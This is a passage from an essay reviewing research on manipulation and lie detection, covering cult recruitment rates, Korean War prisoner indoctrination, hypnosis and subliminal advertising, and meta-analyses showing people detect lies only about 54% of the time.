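In the 1970s many parents believed that new religious movements had found a far more powerful method. One of the most feared was the Unification Church, whose members were known as "Moonies" after its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon. Young, well-educated recruits gave up their careers to sell flowers in the street, and married people Moon chose for them. Some families paid large sums to have their adult children kidnapped and "deprogrammed".

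The sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than a thousand people who agreed to attend the Unification Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) reports that 90% did not join and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years, so fewer than 5% of those who attended were still members after two years. When Barker said on the radio that the church had fewer than 150 members in Britain, indignant listeners called in to disagree. *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) suggests that the movement probably never had more than a few thousand members in the West in the late 1970s and 1980s. Members were very visible, and both the church and its opponents had reasons to exaggerate their number.

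A lasting success rate of up to 5% is low for a technique said to be irresistible, though it is remarkable for a short course that asks people to change their whole lives. No political advertisement changes one viewer in twenty that much. But these people had already agreed to stay with a religious group. If, for example, only one in a thousand of the people members approached had come to a workshop, a 5% success rate would mean one lasting convert per 20,000 approaches.

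An American study found a similar pattern. In *Psychological induction into the large-group*, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter reports that 71% of those who attended a two-day workshop dropped out straight afterwards, and 9% eventually joined. The people who joined held much the same beliefs as those who dropped out late, and felt just as close to the group, but had weaker ties to people outside it. The finding about outside ties is tentative because only about nine of the 104 people in the study joined, but it fits the idea that the group appealed most to people who had less to give up by joining.

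A group can be poor at recruiting and still have great power over those who stay. Singer's *The process of brainwashing* argues that some groups have perfected powerful techniques of persuasion, and describes a couple accused of beating their small son so severely that he died. Their group's leader had said that nobody would go to heaven unless the boy apologised to her grandchild. In 1978 more than 900 people died at Jonestown, a religious settlement in Guyana, most of them from poison their leader told them to take. Barker's figures do not explain such cases. But Jonestown was in remote jungle and had armed guards, and about a third of the dead were children, so persuasion was only part of the cause.

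### Prisoners in Korea and China

Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* traces the idea that new religions controlled people's minds to fears about communism. According to the brainwashing theory, Soviet interrogators developed the techniques for the show trials of the 1930s, and the Chinese refined them and used them on prisoners during the Korean War. *Brainwashing in Korea*, a 1957 newspaper report, quotes a US Air Force surgeon who said that about 70% of captured American soldiers had become traitors.

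Of 7,140 Americans captured in the Korean War, 4,418 returned and 21 refused repatriation, according to figures from the Korean War Educator. Only about one in 210 of those who survived to make the choice stayed, and some of them may have feared punishment at home more than they admired communism.

Both figures can be roughly right, because they measure different things. *Brainwashing*, a 1960 review by Schein, a psychologist who had studied the returning prisoners, reports that estimates of how many had collaborated at least once ranged from 10% to 70%, depending on the definition. Collaboration included signing a peace petition or making a radio broadcast. But there was almost no ideological conversion, and Schein calls the indoctrination programme a dramatic failure. Most prisoners cooperated to survive, after a first winter in which more than 40% died.

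The Chinese captors had great control over the prisoners' lives:

- They separated officers from their men, removed new leaders as they emerged, and used informers so that nobody knew whom to trust.
- They usually withheld letters unless the news was bad or trivial, so that prisoners thought their families had abandoned them.
- They rewarded cooperation with food, cigarettes and freedom of movement, and punished resistance with hard labour or less food and medicine.
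- They gave daily political lectures and made everyone discuss them.

The lectures were the part of the programme most like ordinary persuasion, and they seem to have worked worst. For example, one lecturer told the Americans that very few people in their country owned a car.

Chinese prisons changed a few Western civilians more deeply. In the most intensive version, in Peking, the authorities put the prisoner in a cell with Chinese prisoners who had already begun to "reform". They insulted and sometimes beat him, day and night, for weeks or months, until he made a sincere confession. If he was in chains, he depended on them to eat and use the toilet. As Schein describes it, this destroyed the prisoner's confidence in himself and his old beliefs. He then began to see that his cellmates meant what they said, understood why they thought him guilty, and reinterpreted his own past. For example,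 he came to see an innocent letter about a trip through farmland as economic intelligence for the enemy. Once he confessed on these terms, the others welcomed him and his isolation ended.

Schein estimates that perhaps 50 Westerners at most went through this process. A few still believed in their guilt years later, while several others wondered how they could ever have believed it. Lasting change seems to have required both a highly effective prison and a prisoner who was already inclined to change. Schein had to rely largely on what prisoners said after their release, so his account of what happened in their minds is partly interpretation. His conclusion that the methods were "not diabolical, new, or irresistible" is firmer, since observers could see them.

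### Hypnosis and subliminal messages

Hypnosis can reduce pain and change what some people perceive, but there is little evidence that a manipulator could use it to avoid all this effort and make people act against their will. In 1965 Martin Orne and Frederick Evans told hypnotised people to pick up a venomous snake and to throw acid at an assistant, with hidden precautions to prevent injury. Five of six obeyed, but so did all six people in another group who were pretending to be hypnotised. Participants later said, much as Milgram's volunteers had, that they had been sure the experimenter would keep everyone safe. The groups were tiny, but the result shows that obedience under hypnosis need not be due to the hypnosis.

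Subliminal messages, which appear too briefly for people to notice, owe their reputation to a fraud. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have increased sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola at a cinema by flashing messages on the screen. He later admitted making up the data. Trappey combined later studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* and found a correlation of only about 0.06 between subliminal advertising and what people chose.

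The effect may be larger when the message fits something the person already wants. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* (Bustin, Jones and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which a hidden brand name made people more inclined to order an iced tea, but only if they were thirsty. In their own online study, Bustin and colleagues flashed either "Red Bull" or a scrambled version of the name to 140 people for a thirtieth of a second, then asked how likely they would be to order the drink if they had to stay up late. The average answer on a seven-point scale was 3.4 after the brand name and 2.6 after the scrambled letters, but only people who enjoy risk and novelty clearly responded.

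These results are weak evidence. Bustin and colleagues could not control the exact timing on participants' own screens, so some people may have partly seen the words, and nobody made a real purchase. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) also warns that researchers studying such hidden or subtle cues have relied on small studies and published mostly the successful ones.

Longer exposure doesn't seem to help. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem listened for a month to tapes with hidden messages. The researchers had secretly switched some of the labels. Neither kind of tape had the effect its makers claimed, although listeners improved somewhat in both memory and self-esteem whichever tape they had.

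### What the successes have in common

The cases of successful manipulation share six conditions, though few have all of them. Most depend more on resources than on skill with words.

| Condition | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the setting | Milgram's experimenter in the room, or a police cell | Premises, staff, and sometimes guards |
| Repeated contact | Weeks of messages from a fake lover | Mostly time, with some skill in keeping the person interested |
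| Trust | Yale's reputation, or a fraudster posing as a doctor | A respected position, or the skill to fake one or earn trust slowly |
| Dependence | A prisoner in chains whose cellmates have to feed him | Power over something the person needs |
| Incentives | Extra food, or a deal for a suspect who confesses | Money, goods or the power to punish |
| Choice of target | An email that only a few people would answer | Enough attempts to find the right people, or the skill to recognise them |

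Skill still helps. Schein thinks that Peking's prison was more successful than others partly because its staff were more skilled and motivated. Con artists also have to invent stories, answer doubts and judge when to ask for money. But an organisation can turn much of this into a routine that ordinary people can follow. The accomplices in Franzen and Mader's experiment were student assistants who only had to say yes or no, and Russano's interrogators learned their tactics in advance.

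Resources can also make up for a lack of skill. A fraudster who fools one person in 10,000 and approaches a million will have 100 victims. One who is ten times as convincing, but can approach only 10,000 people, will have ten.

Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between debaters and AI mostly lacked these conditions, so it can't show how much someone could influence a person who trusted them, saw them every day and had nobody else to ask.

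## How accurately people tell lies from truths

Many of the manipulators in these cases lied and depended on nobody noticing. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) measured how well people can recognise lies by combining the results of 206 published and unpublished documents, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. It included only studies in which people judged strangers in real time, without training, a polygraph or any other aid. In a typical study, about 41 people each judged 16 speakers, who each made one statement lasting a little under a minute.

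On average, people who judged whether others were lying got it right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

Average accuracy varies little between studies. The averages for individual groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, but the extreme results came from small studies, where chance has the largest effect. After allowing for chance, Bond and DePaulo estimated a standard deviation between studies of only about 4.5 percentage points. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2022) report an average of 55% in a later experiment with 19,348 judgments, almost twice as many as in any earlier study.

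The judges believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies, so they judged 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies correctly. Overall, they believed about 57% of the statements, although only half were honest. This tendency to judge more statements true than the evidence warrants is called truth bias, and it explains most of the gap between the two accuracy figures. Someone who believed 57% of statements at random would judge 57% of the truths and 43% of the lies correctly, and the judges did only about 4 points better on each.

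### Two measures of the same ability

Bond and DePaulo also express accuracy as a standardised difference, d, of about 0.40, which is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. This describes the same performance as 54% accuracy, although it sounds more impressive.

Researchers calculate d by taking the difference between how often judges believe truths and how often they believe lies, then dividing it by the standard deviation across judges. With the rounded figures, the difference is 61 − 53 = 8 percentage points, so a d of 0.40 implies a standard deviation of about 20 points. Much of this variation is luck, because a judge in a typical study hears about eight truths and eight lies, and chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 18 points on eight statements.

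Signal detection theory provides another measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It assumes that each statement gives the judge an impression of honesty, and that the judge believes any statement whose impression passes some threshold. The impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for truths and one for lies. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations of the impressions, is d′. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, then

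d′ = z(0.61) − z(0.53) ≈ 0.28 − 0.08 = 0.20.

Calculating d′ separately for each group of judges and taking the average gives 0.24.

The two measures differ because d compares the gap with the spread between judges' scores, while d′ compares it with the spread between impressions of single statements. If the same judges heard 32 truths and 32 lies, luck would average out more, the standard deviation across judges would fall to about 13 points, and d would rise to about 0.6. The judges would be no better at spotting lies, so d′ would still be 0.20.

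Truth bias does not explain people's low overall accuracy, because a judge with a d′ of 0.20 and no truth bias would still correctly classify only 54% of both truths and lies.

### Truth-default theory

The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks that truth bias usually helps people. According to his theory, summarised in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, people normally accept what they hear without considering that it might be a lie. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning. Believing by default makes communication efficient, and it is usually correct because most people are honest most of the time. Levine adds in *Deception and Deception Detection* that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) suggest in *Why Don't People Lie More?* that people are honest partly because they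 wrongly believe the truth is more persuasive.

Lie-detection experiments ask people to look for lies, which suspends their usual assumption that others are honest. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) argues that without such a prompt, people detect almost no lies as they hear them. His favourite example is the research assistant who poses as an ordinary participant, as in Asch's conformity experiments. Real participants almost never suspect these assistants. Milgram's volunteers are a partial exception, since many later said they had doubted that the shocks were real, though some may have said so to excuse what they did.

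Chris Street offers a different explanation of truth bias. He argues that when a speaker's behaviour tells people little, they make an informed guess based on what they know about the situation. In experiments by Street and colleagues (2016), information about the context swayed judgments when the speaker's behaviour was uninformative, but less so as it became more revealing. On this account, people believe others because most statements are true, and lean towards disbelief where they expect lies.

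### How the share of lies changes accuracy

Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's analysis, 343 heard equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the same data from the standpoint of truth-default theory, and examines what this even split implies. It matters because people classify truths and lies with different accuracy. Levine and Hee Sun Park expressed the relationship as a simple model:

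accuracy = truth accuracy × share of truths + lie accuracy × share of lies.

If one statement in ten is a lie, a judge with the average rates will be right

0.61 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.1 = 59.6%

of the time. If nine in ten are lies, the figure is 48.4%. The table compares this judge with someone who believes everything, and shows how often the judge is right when calling a statement a lie.

| Share of lies | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of believing everything | Judge's accusations that are right |
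|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.6% | 90% | 12% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 48.4% | 10% | 92% |

The figure is only 12% because most of the statements are honest. Out of 1,000 statements, 100 are lies, and the judge spots 47 of them. The judge also disbelieves 39% of the 900 truths, which is 351 false accusations. That makes 398 accusations, of which 47, or about 12%, are right. A statement picked at random has a 10% chance of being a lie, so the judge's disbelief adds almost no information.

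The model assumes that the judge's two rates stay the same when the share of lies changes. Levine and colleagues tested this in 2014 in three experiments with 568 people. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the share of honest statements, both for people who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched. *Interpersonal deception theory*, which communication researcher Judee Burgoon helped develop, holds instead that participants in a conversation are sensitive to whether the other person is lying. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to Burgoon, defends the model against this view.

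Outside experiments, people often know something about how common lies are. A customs officer, for example, probably starts out more suspicious than a friend. Bond and DePaulo point out that liars also adapt, and can be expected to prefer lying where people are most trusting. The model's figures are therefore best read as a guide to people who don't know how many lies to expect.

Levine reports that warning people about possible lies makes them better at classifying lies but worse at classifying truths, so overall accuracy stays about the same when half the statements are lies. If a warning raised accuracy on lies by 10 points to 57% and lowered accuracy on truths by 10 points to 51%, overall accuracy would fall from 59.6% to 51.6% when one statement in ten is a lie. The warning may still be worthwhile when a missed lie could cost someone their savings and a false accusation would cause only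 embarrassment.

*The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel and colleagues, 2020) reports that distrustful people rated liars as more honest than truth-tellers. Levine doubts this result because the behaviours that people wrongly associate with lying are mostly unrelated to it, so relying on them should push accuracy towards chance, not far below it.

### Are the experiments too artificial?

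Bond and DePaulo found that judges were right 53.9% of the time when speakers had an incentive to be believed, and 53.4% when they had none. In the 20 studies that deliberately varied the incentive, motivated speakers' lies were slightly easier to detect, by about 0.17 standard deviations. Both differences are small, although critics have long argued that people would do better with real lies because speakers in many experiments have little to lose, and so may have no guilt or fear to give them away.

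The incentive had a clearer effect on whether speakers seemed honest. In silent videos, judges believed 54% of statements by unmotivated speakers and 47% of those by motivated ones. An honest person who badly needs to be believed may therefore look like a liar. Most experimental incentives are much weaker than the threat of prison, but Bond and DePaulo say accuracy for high-stakes lies is also within a few points of 50%.

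Another complaint is that judges usually watch passively. Judges who talked to the speaker themselves were right about 52% of the time, compared with 54% for people watching someone else's conversation. Direct comparisons found no significant difference in accuracy. But people who took part in the conversation believed 65% of statements, compared with 56% for onlookers. Levine adds that hearing someone answer questions makes people more likely to believe them, without improving accuracy. The Psychologist reports that he and his colleagues expect much better results from experts who ask strategic questions, a different skill from chatting.

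The judges in Bond and DePaulo's analysis were also strangers to the speakers, whereas people often lie to those who know them. In direct comparisons, judges who had seen the speaker beforehand scored 55.9%, against 52.3% for those who had not. Bond and DePaulo report that long-term acquaintances also score within a few points of 50%, and that people are reluctant to think of someone familiar as a liar.

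A more serious objection is that experiments remove the information that would expose a lie. If a friend falsely says she spent last night at home watching television, you are more likely to catch the lie if you know her street had a power cut. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) describes a study, cited by Levine, in which students' accuracy was close to chance in general but 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus. If they were equally accurate with truths and lies, 69% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, five times the usual figure.

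Even at 69% accuracy, about four accusations in five would be wrong if only one statement in ten were a lie. In *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* (2024), participants tended to give too little weight to how likely a claimed outcome was, though those who gave it more weight were better at telling honest reports from false ones. Participants were also more suspicious of others when they had just lied themselves.

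The 54% figure is therefore good evidence of how well people judge a stranger's manner and words on the spot, but much weaker evidence of how long a lie will go undetected among people who can compare it with the facts.

### Confidence

People who are sure they have spotted a liar are not much more likely to be right. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 samples and found a correlation of 0.04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy, which was not significantly different from zero. Differences in confidence therefore account for less than 0.2% of the variation in accuracy.

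Judges were more confident when they were rating a truth, so their confidence is weak evidence that a statement is true. But their confidence also rose with their tendency to believe people and their closeness to the speaker. A wife may feel certain that her husband is telling the truth because she knows him well, rather than because of anything she has noticed.

Professional experience can increase confidence without improving accuracy. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe a study in which experienced detectives and students watched the same interviews. The detectives were no more accurate, but they were more confident and more likely to think that an honest person was lying. Detectives often use such judgments to decide whom to interrogate, so a mistake can expose an innocent person to pressure that produces a false confession.

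### How people discover real lies

In 2002 Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered and how they found out. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, summarises the results. Other people had revealed 32% of the lies, physical evidence 18% and unprompted confessions 8%, and many of the rest came out through a combination of methods. The students had discovered only 14.9% of the lies at the time they were told. They had discovered just 2.4% from the liar's behaviour or way of speaking alone.

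Behaviour may still matter earlier, by giving someone a reason to look for evidence. In *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, Novotny, Carr and colleagues (2018) asked some students how they had discovered a lie and others how they had come to suspect one. Only 1% of the first group mentioned behaviour, compared with 43% of the second. In a follow-up study, behaviour made up 14% of the reasons for discovering a lie and 38% of the reasons for suspecting one. Masip and Sánchez (2019) re-examined the data in *How People Really Suspect Lies* and agreed that behaviour plays a larger part in suspicion than in discovery. But they found that other information, such as inconsistencies and third-party reports, tended to matter more even for suspicion.

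Another survey gave a less clear result. In *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, Sánchez and Masip (2020) first asked 70 students how lies can be detected, then how they had detected lies themselves. Of the 26 who described one particular lie, all had mentioned behaviour when asked about lies in general, and 19% had mentioned evidence, confessions or other context. When describing the lie they had detected, 81% mentioned behaviour and 73% mentioned context. The first question may have led them to think of behaviour, although an earlier study with the same order of questions found that people mostly recalled context.

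All these surveys leave out lies that nobody discovered, so they show how lies come to light but not what share of them do. They may also exaggerate the role of evidence, because a person who was sure of a lie but never proved it might not count it as discovered.

### Truth-default theory and vigilance

Levine claims that the possibility of a lie usually doesn't occur to listeners, while Sperber and colleagues hold that listeners are vigilant. These views conflict less than they seem to. Vigilant listeners rely largely on their other beliefs and on what they know about the speaker, and most lie-detection experiments give people almost no relevant information of either kind. Poor scores are therefore weak evidence against vigilance. Levine also expects people to detect lies much better when they can check facts and weigh motives.

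The triggers in his theory are mostly things a vigilant listener would notice. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* (2020) reports an experiment on statements about sexual harassment. Most people who had no further information believed all the statements. Those who learned of a possible motive to lie believed the statements less, except for the high-quality ones.

The two theories still disagree about what listeners do before something triggers suspicion. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, notes that people in typical experiments seldom judge whether a speaker is honest unless someone asks them to. This supports Levine on conscious doubt. But listeners could be checking unconsciously, and they would not report a check that found nothing wrong. Both theories predict that people will react to an obvious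 contradiction, so it may be hard to tell the theories apart by experiment.

The evidence fits less well with the idea that people protect themselves by watching for signs of insincerity. *Deception detection research* makes this criticism of the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who argues that listeners should monitor speakers for signs that they can't be trusted.

It also affects the evolutionary argument for vigilance. In the earlier example, where a truth was worth 1 unit, a lie cost 3 and 60% of statements were true, a listener with the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found would get

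0.6 × 0.61 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.53 × 3 ≈ −0.27 per statement,

and would still be better off not listening. If 90% of statements were true, the same listener would gain about 0.39, less than the 0.6 from believing everything. Judging strangers by how they come across therefore can't be what makes listening worthwhile, at least with these numbers.

Discovering lies later may do more to keep speakers honest than catching them as they are told. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who find out they have been deceived shun the liar and warn others, so a lie that succeeds at first can still hurt the liar in the long run. This is most likely to deter friends, colleagues and traders who need to keep their reputation, and does little to deter a stranger who leaves with the money or a fraudster who can start again under another name.

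## Why behaviour reveals so little, and whether some people read it better

People judge strangers' honesty correctly only 54% of the time. They may be looking for the wrong signs, or liars may show too few signs for anyone to do much better. Researchers have tested both explanations and searched for rare individuals who can reliably detect lies.

### The idea that lies leak out

Sigmund Freud wrote that when a person keeps a secret, "betrayal oozes out of him at every pore". *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (Ekman and Friesen, 1969) quotes the line and builds a theory on it. The paper distinguishes leakage, which reveals what the person is hiding, from deception clues, which reveal only that the person is hiding something. An angry man who claims to be calm might leak his anger by clenching a fist, while an odd pause would be only a deception clue.

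According to the National Academies of the United States, the theory assumes that a person who knowingly lies enters a different psychological state from one who tells the truth. Fear, guilt or delight at fooling someone then affects the face, voice and body. Liars try to suppress these signs, but they concentrate on the parts of the body that others watch. *The effect of lying upon foot and leg movement* explains that researchers therefore looked at the feet, because most people learn to control their words, faces and even their hands, but their feet are largely hidden and they seldom think about them. Ekman and Friesen also thought that true feelings could show in facial expressions too brief for the liar to stop.

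An early experiment by Ekman's group gave the theory some support. Observers who saw only people's faces rated them more favourably when they lied than when they were honest, while observers who saw only their bodies did the opposite.

### Testing 158 cues

In 2003 Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined 120 studies that had compared liars with truth-tellers. The studies gave 1,338 estimates for 158 cues, which are features of speech or behaviour that differ, or that people think differ, between the two groups. Most of the cues had little or no relationship with lying. The typical difference was about 0.10 standard deviations, so someone who relied on a typical cue would be right about 52% of the time.

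In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) converted these results into correlations. The correlation between lying and eye contact was 0.00, across 32 studies of nearly 1,500 people. For movements of the feet and legs it was −0.07, across 28 studies, so liars, if anything, moved them slightly less. Blinking, fidgeting and shifts of posture were also almost useless as signs of lying.

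A few cues did somewhat better. Liars gave fewer details, told less plausible stories, and sounded tenser and higher-pitched. Levine calls the number of details probably the best-documented cue, and its correlation with lying was −0.20. If half of the statements were lies, sorting them by detail alone would classify about 58% of them correctly. Even this assumes that the statements are comparable, since a talkative liar may give more details than an honest person who says little.

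Averages over so many studies could hide cues that appear only when the liar has something to lose. DePaulo and colleagues found stronger cues when speakers were motivated to succeed, and when they lied about something they had done wrong. Several weak cues might also work well together. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke tested this on public appeals for missing relatives, some of them made by the killer. She and her colleagues combined facial expressions, such as a smile or a raised eyebrow, with the number of words and the use of tentative phrases like "I guess". The combination identified honest appeals with 90% accuracy. But it no longer worked when ten Brinke tried it on new cases, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*.

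That failure illustrates a common problem. If researchers measure many behaviours in a few people, some combination will separate the liars from the others by chance. Even if none of the 158 cues had any connection with lying, testing each once at the usual 5% level would make about eight look significant. Levine complains that researchers in this field often fit elaborate models to their data and seldom check them on new cases.

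In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), Timothy Luke used simulations to show how small studies and selective publication could greatly inflate the apparent strength of cues. The largest correlations in Hartwig and Bond's table fit this concern. Seeming indifferent, for example, has a correlation of 0.45 with lying, but that figure comes from only 100 people. Luke's simulations suggest that even the modest averages from 2003 are probably too high. They do not prove that every cue is an illusion, and the finding about details rests on 24 studies.

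*Deception detection research* concludes that the evidence has refuted the popular belief that liars give off signs that make them easy to catch. That seems right if the claim is only that catching them isn't easy. The evidence doesn't rule out weak cues, or stronger ones in situations that few researchers have studied.

### Wrong beliefs or weak cues?

Many researchers used to think people detect lies poorly because false beliefs lead them to watch for the wrong things. A survey of 58 countries seemed to support this. In 51 of them, the most common belief about liars concerned gaze, usually that liars look away, yet eye contact reveals almost nothing about whether someone is lying.

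Hartwig and Bond doubted that people know which behaviours they watch for when judging whether someone is lying, so instead of asking, they collected 153 samples in which researchers had measured both how speakers behaved and whether judges thought they were lying. The table compares the results with DePaulo's data on actual lying. A correlation of zero means no relationship.

| Speaker's behaviour | Correlation with seeming to lie | Correlation with lying |
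|---|---|---|
| Seems incompetent | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Seems ambivalent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Tells a less plausible story | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Sounds uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Gives fewer details | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Seems nervous | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Looks away | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Makes less eye contact | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Gaze influences people's judgments only modestly, despite what they say in surveys. They respond more to whether a story is plausible and detailed, which is somewhat related to whether it is true. Across 57 cues, those more strongly related to lying tended to affect judgments more (r = 0.59), and Hartwig and Bond found no cue that people reliably interpreted in the wrong direction. People's main error was to give cues too much weight, since the average cue had a correlation of 0.25 with judgments but only 0.09 with lying.

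The first row is an exception. Apparent incompetence affected judgments more than anything else in the table, but it had almost no relationship with lying. The evidence on actual lying comes from only 90 people, so the true relationship could be stronger. If it isn't, people who seem incompetent are being judged dishonest without good reason.

To compare the two explanations, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. In this model, a judge can't observe the truth directly and has to infer it from cues, much as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. If errors in predicting lies from cues are unrelated to errors in predicting judgments from them, then

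accuracy = R(lying) × R(judgment) × G

where

- accuracy is the correlation between people's judgments and the truth;
- R(lying) is how well the best combination of cues predicts who is lying;
- R(judgment) is how well the best combination of cues predicts whom people will judge to be lying;
- G is how closely those two sets of predictions match.

If people relied on the wrong cues, G would be low. If liars gave off few cues, R(lying) would be low. Hartwig and Bond's figures are

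0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93.

The 0.21 expresses roughly the same performance as 54% accuracy or a d of about 0.40. The cues people use match the cues that work almost perfectly, at 0.93, but those cues predict lying poorly.

If people chose cues perfectly and nothing else changed, accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.36 × 0.63 ≈ 0.23. In studies of other kinds of judgment, cues predict the truth with an average correlation of 0.80. If lies were that predictable and people used cues no better than they do now, accuracy would rise to 0.80 × 0.63 × 0.93 ≈ 0.47.

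Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 from the other three figures, assuming that the two kinds of error are unrelated. If the errors are correlated as strongly as researchers have found in other fields, G would fall to between 0.73 and 0.86. People would then be choosing cues less well than the 0.93 suggests, but the shortage of good cues would still be the larger problem.

Behaviour may reveal so little about lying for several reasons. Most people lie fairly often, so they get plenty of practice. Honest people also want to be believed, so they too choose their words carefully and try to look sincere. In most experiments nobody challenges the speaker's story, which makes lying easier than it might be elsewhere.

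### How much judges differ

A few people could still be excellent judges even if average accuracy is 54%. In 2008 Bond and DePaulo looked for them in 247 samples of people who had judged strangers without special aids. The samples came from 142 studies and included 19,801 judges and 2,945 speakers, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*.

They had to separate ability from luck, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for persuaders. Bond and DePaulo developed a statistical correction that estimates how much judges' scores would differ on an infinitely long test. Suppose, for example, that judges assess 16 statements each and their scores have a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. If everyone had a true accuracy of 54%, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12.46. The true spread would then be

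√(12.5² − 12.46²) ≈ 1 point.

Bond and DePaulo estimated that the true spread in judges' ability was less than 1 percentage point. If ability follows a bell curve with a spread of 1 point, a one-in-a-thousand judge would be right about 57% of the time, and a one-in-a-million judge about 59%. The best individual scores were around 75%, but guesswork could have produced scores just as high.

Judges differed more in how willing they were to believe people than in how well they could tell lies from truth. A sceptical friend who catches many lies may therefore be no better than others at telling the two apart, and may also disbelieve many truthful people.

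### The search for truth wizards

A high score on a short test is weak evidence of talent. If 1,000 people with a true accuracy of 54% each judge 20 statements, about 15 of them will score 80% or more by luck.

This problem is central to a dispute about "truth wizards", Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman's name for people who seemed exceptionally good at catching lies. They tested about 20,000 people, including police officers, lawyers, psychologists and students, and identified about 50 wizards. Candidates first watched ten people give an opinion that was either sincere or false. Those who judged at least nine correctly took two more ten-statement tests, one about a theft and one about feelings, and had to get at least eight right on each. O'Sullivan and Ekman also recognised some people who reached this standard on only one of the two.

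In 2007 Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal argued that chance could explain the wizards. As a rough calculation, if all 20,000 people had a true accuracy of 54%, about 400 would pass the first test. If all of those took the other two, about 3 would pass both and about 65 would pass exactly one. Luck could easily produce 50 people who passed two tests, but not 50 who passed all three. Bond and Uysal also argued that the testing did not meet the usual standards for measuring ability, and that there was no convincing evidence of any wizard.

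O'Sullivan replied that her critics had ignored one class of experts and misdescribed how she and Ekman chose the others. She also reported that experts from different professions made different, consistent patterns of errors. Guessing wouldn't produce such patterns, so they would be good evidence of real ability if they also appeared in new groups.

The small spread in Bond and DePaulo's results does not rule out a few people who are much better than the rest. If one person in 400 were truly 80% accurate and everyone else were 54% accurate, the spread would be only about 1.3 points, which is hard to distinguish from their estimate of just under 1 point. Retesting is a better way to find such people. Among 20,000 people, about 30 of the 50 experts would get at least 16 out of 20 on a first test, but so would about 300 ordinary people. If everyone who passed took a second test, about 20 of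 the experts would pass again, compared with about 5 of the others.

In a study published in 2008, Gary Bond, a different researcher from Charles Bond, tested 112 law enforcement officers and 122 students on videos of paroled criminals, then retested the high scorers. Two women who worked as prison officers stayed above 80%. Repeated high scores are stronger evidence of ability than a single one, but two people are too few to show how common such ability is or whether it extends to other kinds of liars.

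### Police and other professionals

Police officers, judges and customs officers are generally no better than students at detecting lies, even though they deal with liars at work. Bond and DePaulo found no advantage for people with this kind of experience in either of their analyses.

US Secret Service agents stood out in an experiment that Ekman and O'Sullivan published in 1991. The 34 agents averaged 64% on a test of ten videos, compared with 53% for students. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and polygraph examiners all scored much closer to chance than the agents did. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because it would shift the average of a group of 34 by only about 3 points. But the agents all watched the same ten women, and may just have been good at reading those women.

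O'Sullivan argued that police officers detect lies poorly in most experiments because they are judging students who tell unimportant lies. Science News reports that she and her colleagues found officers were much better at detecting serious lies told by real suspects. In a 2004 study by Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and Ray Bull, 99 British officers watched clips of police interviews with suspects and told lies from truths with about 65% accuracy.

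These results suggest that some real lies are easier to detect than laboratory ones, although Bond and DePaulo found that highly motivated liars were no easier to detect than other liars. The results do not show that the police have a special skill, since laypeople might do equally well with the same clips. Studies that gave both groups the same statements have generally found little or no difference between them.

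### Looking honest

Bond and DePaulo found much larger differences between speakers than between judges. Some people seem honest whether or not they are telling the truth, while others seem dishonest even when they are sincere. Baby-faced people tend to seem honest. In Hartwig and Bond's data, the correlation between having a baby face and seeming to lie was −0.37, as strong as the correlation between giving more details and seeming to lie.

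Suppose judges believe each person's truths 8 percentage points more often than that person's lies, which is the average gap Bond and DePaulo found.

| Speaker | Truths believed | Lies believed | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-looking | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Average | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Dishonest-looking | 45% | 37% | 54% |

Judges believe the honest-looking speaker's lies more often than the dishonest-looking speaker's truths. Bond and DePaulo found the same pattern in real data, where how credible someone looked affected whether judges believed them more than whether they were being honest did. The judges' overall accuracy is the same for all three speakers, so an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would miss the difference in how often each speaker is believed.

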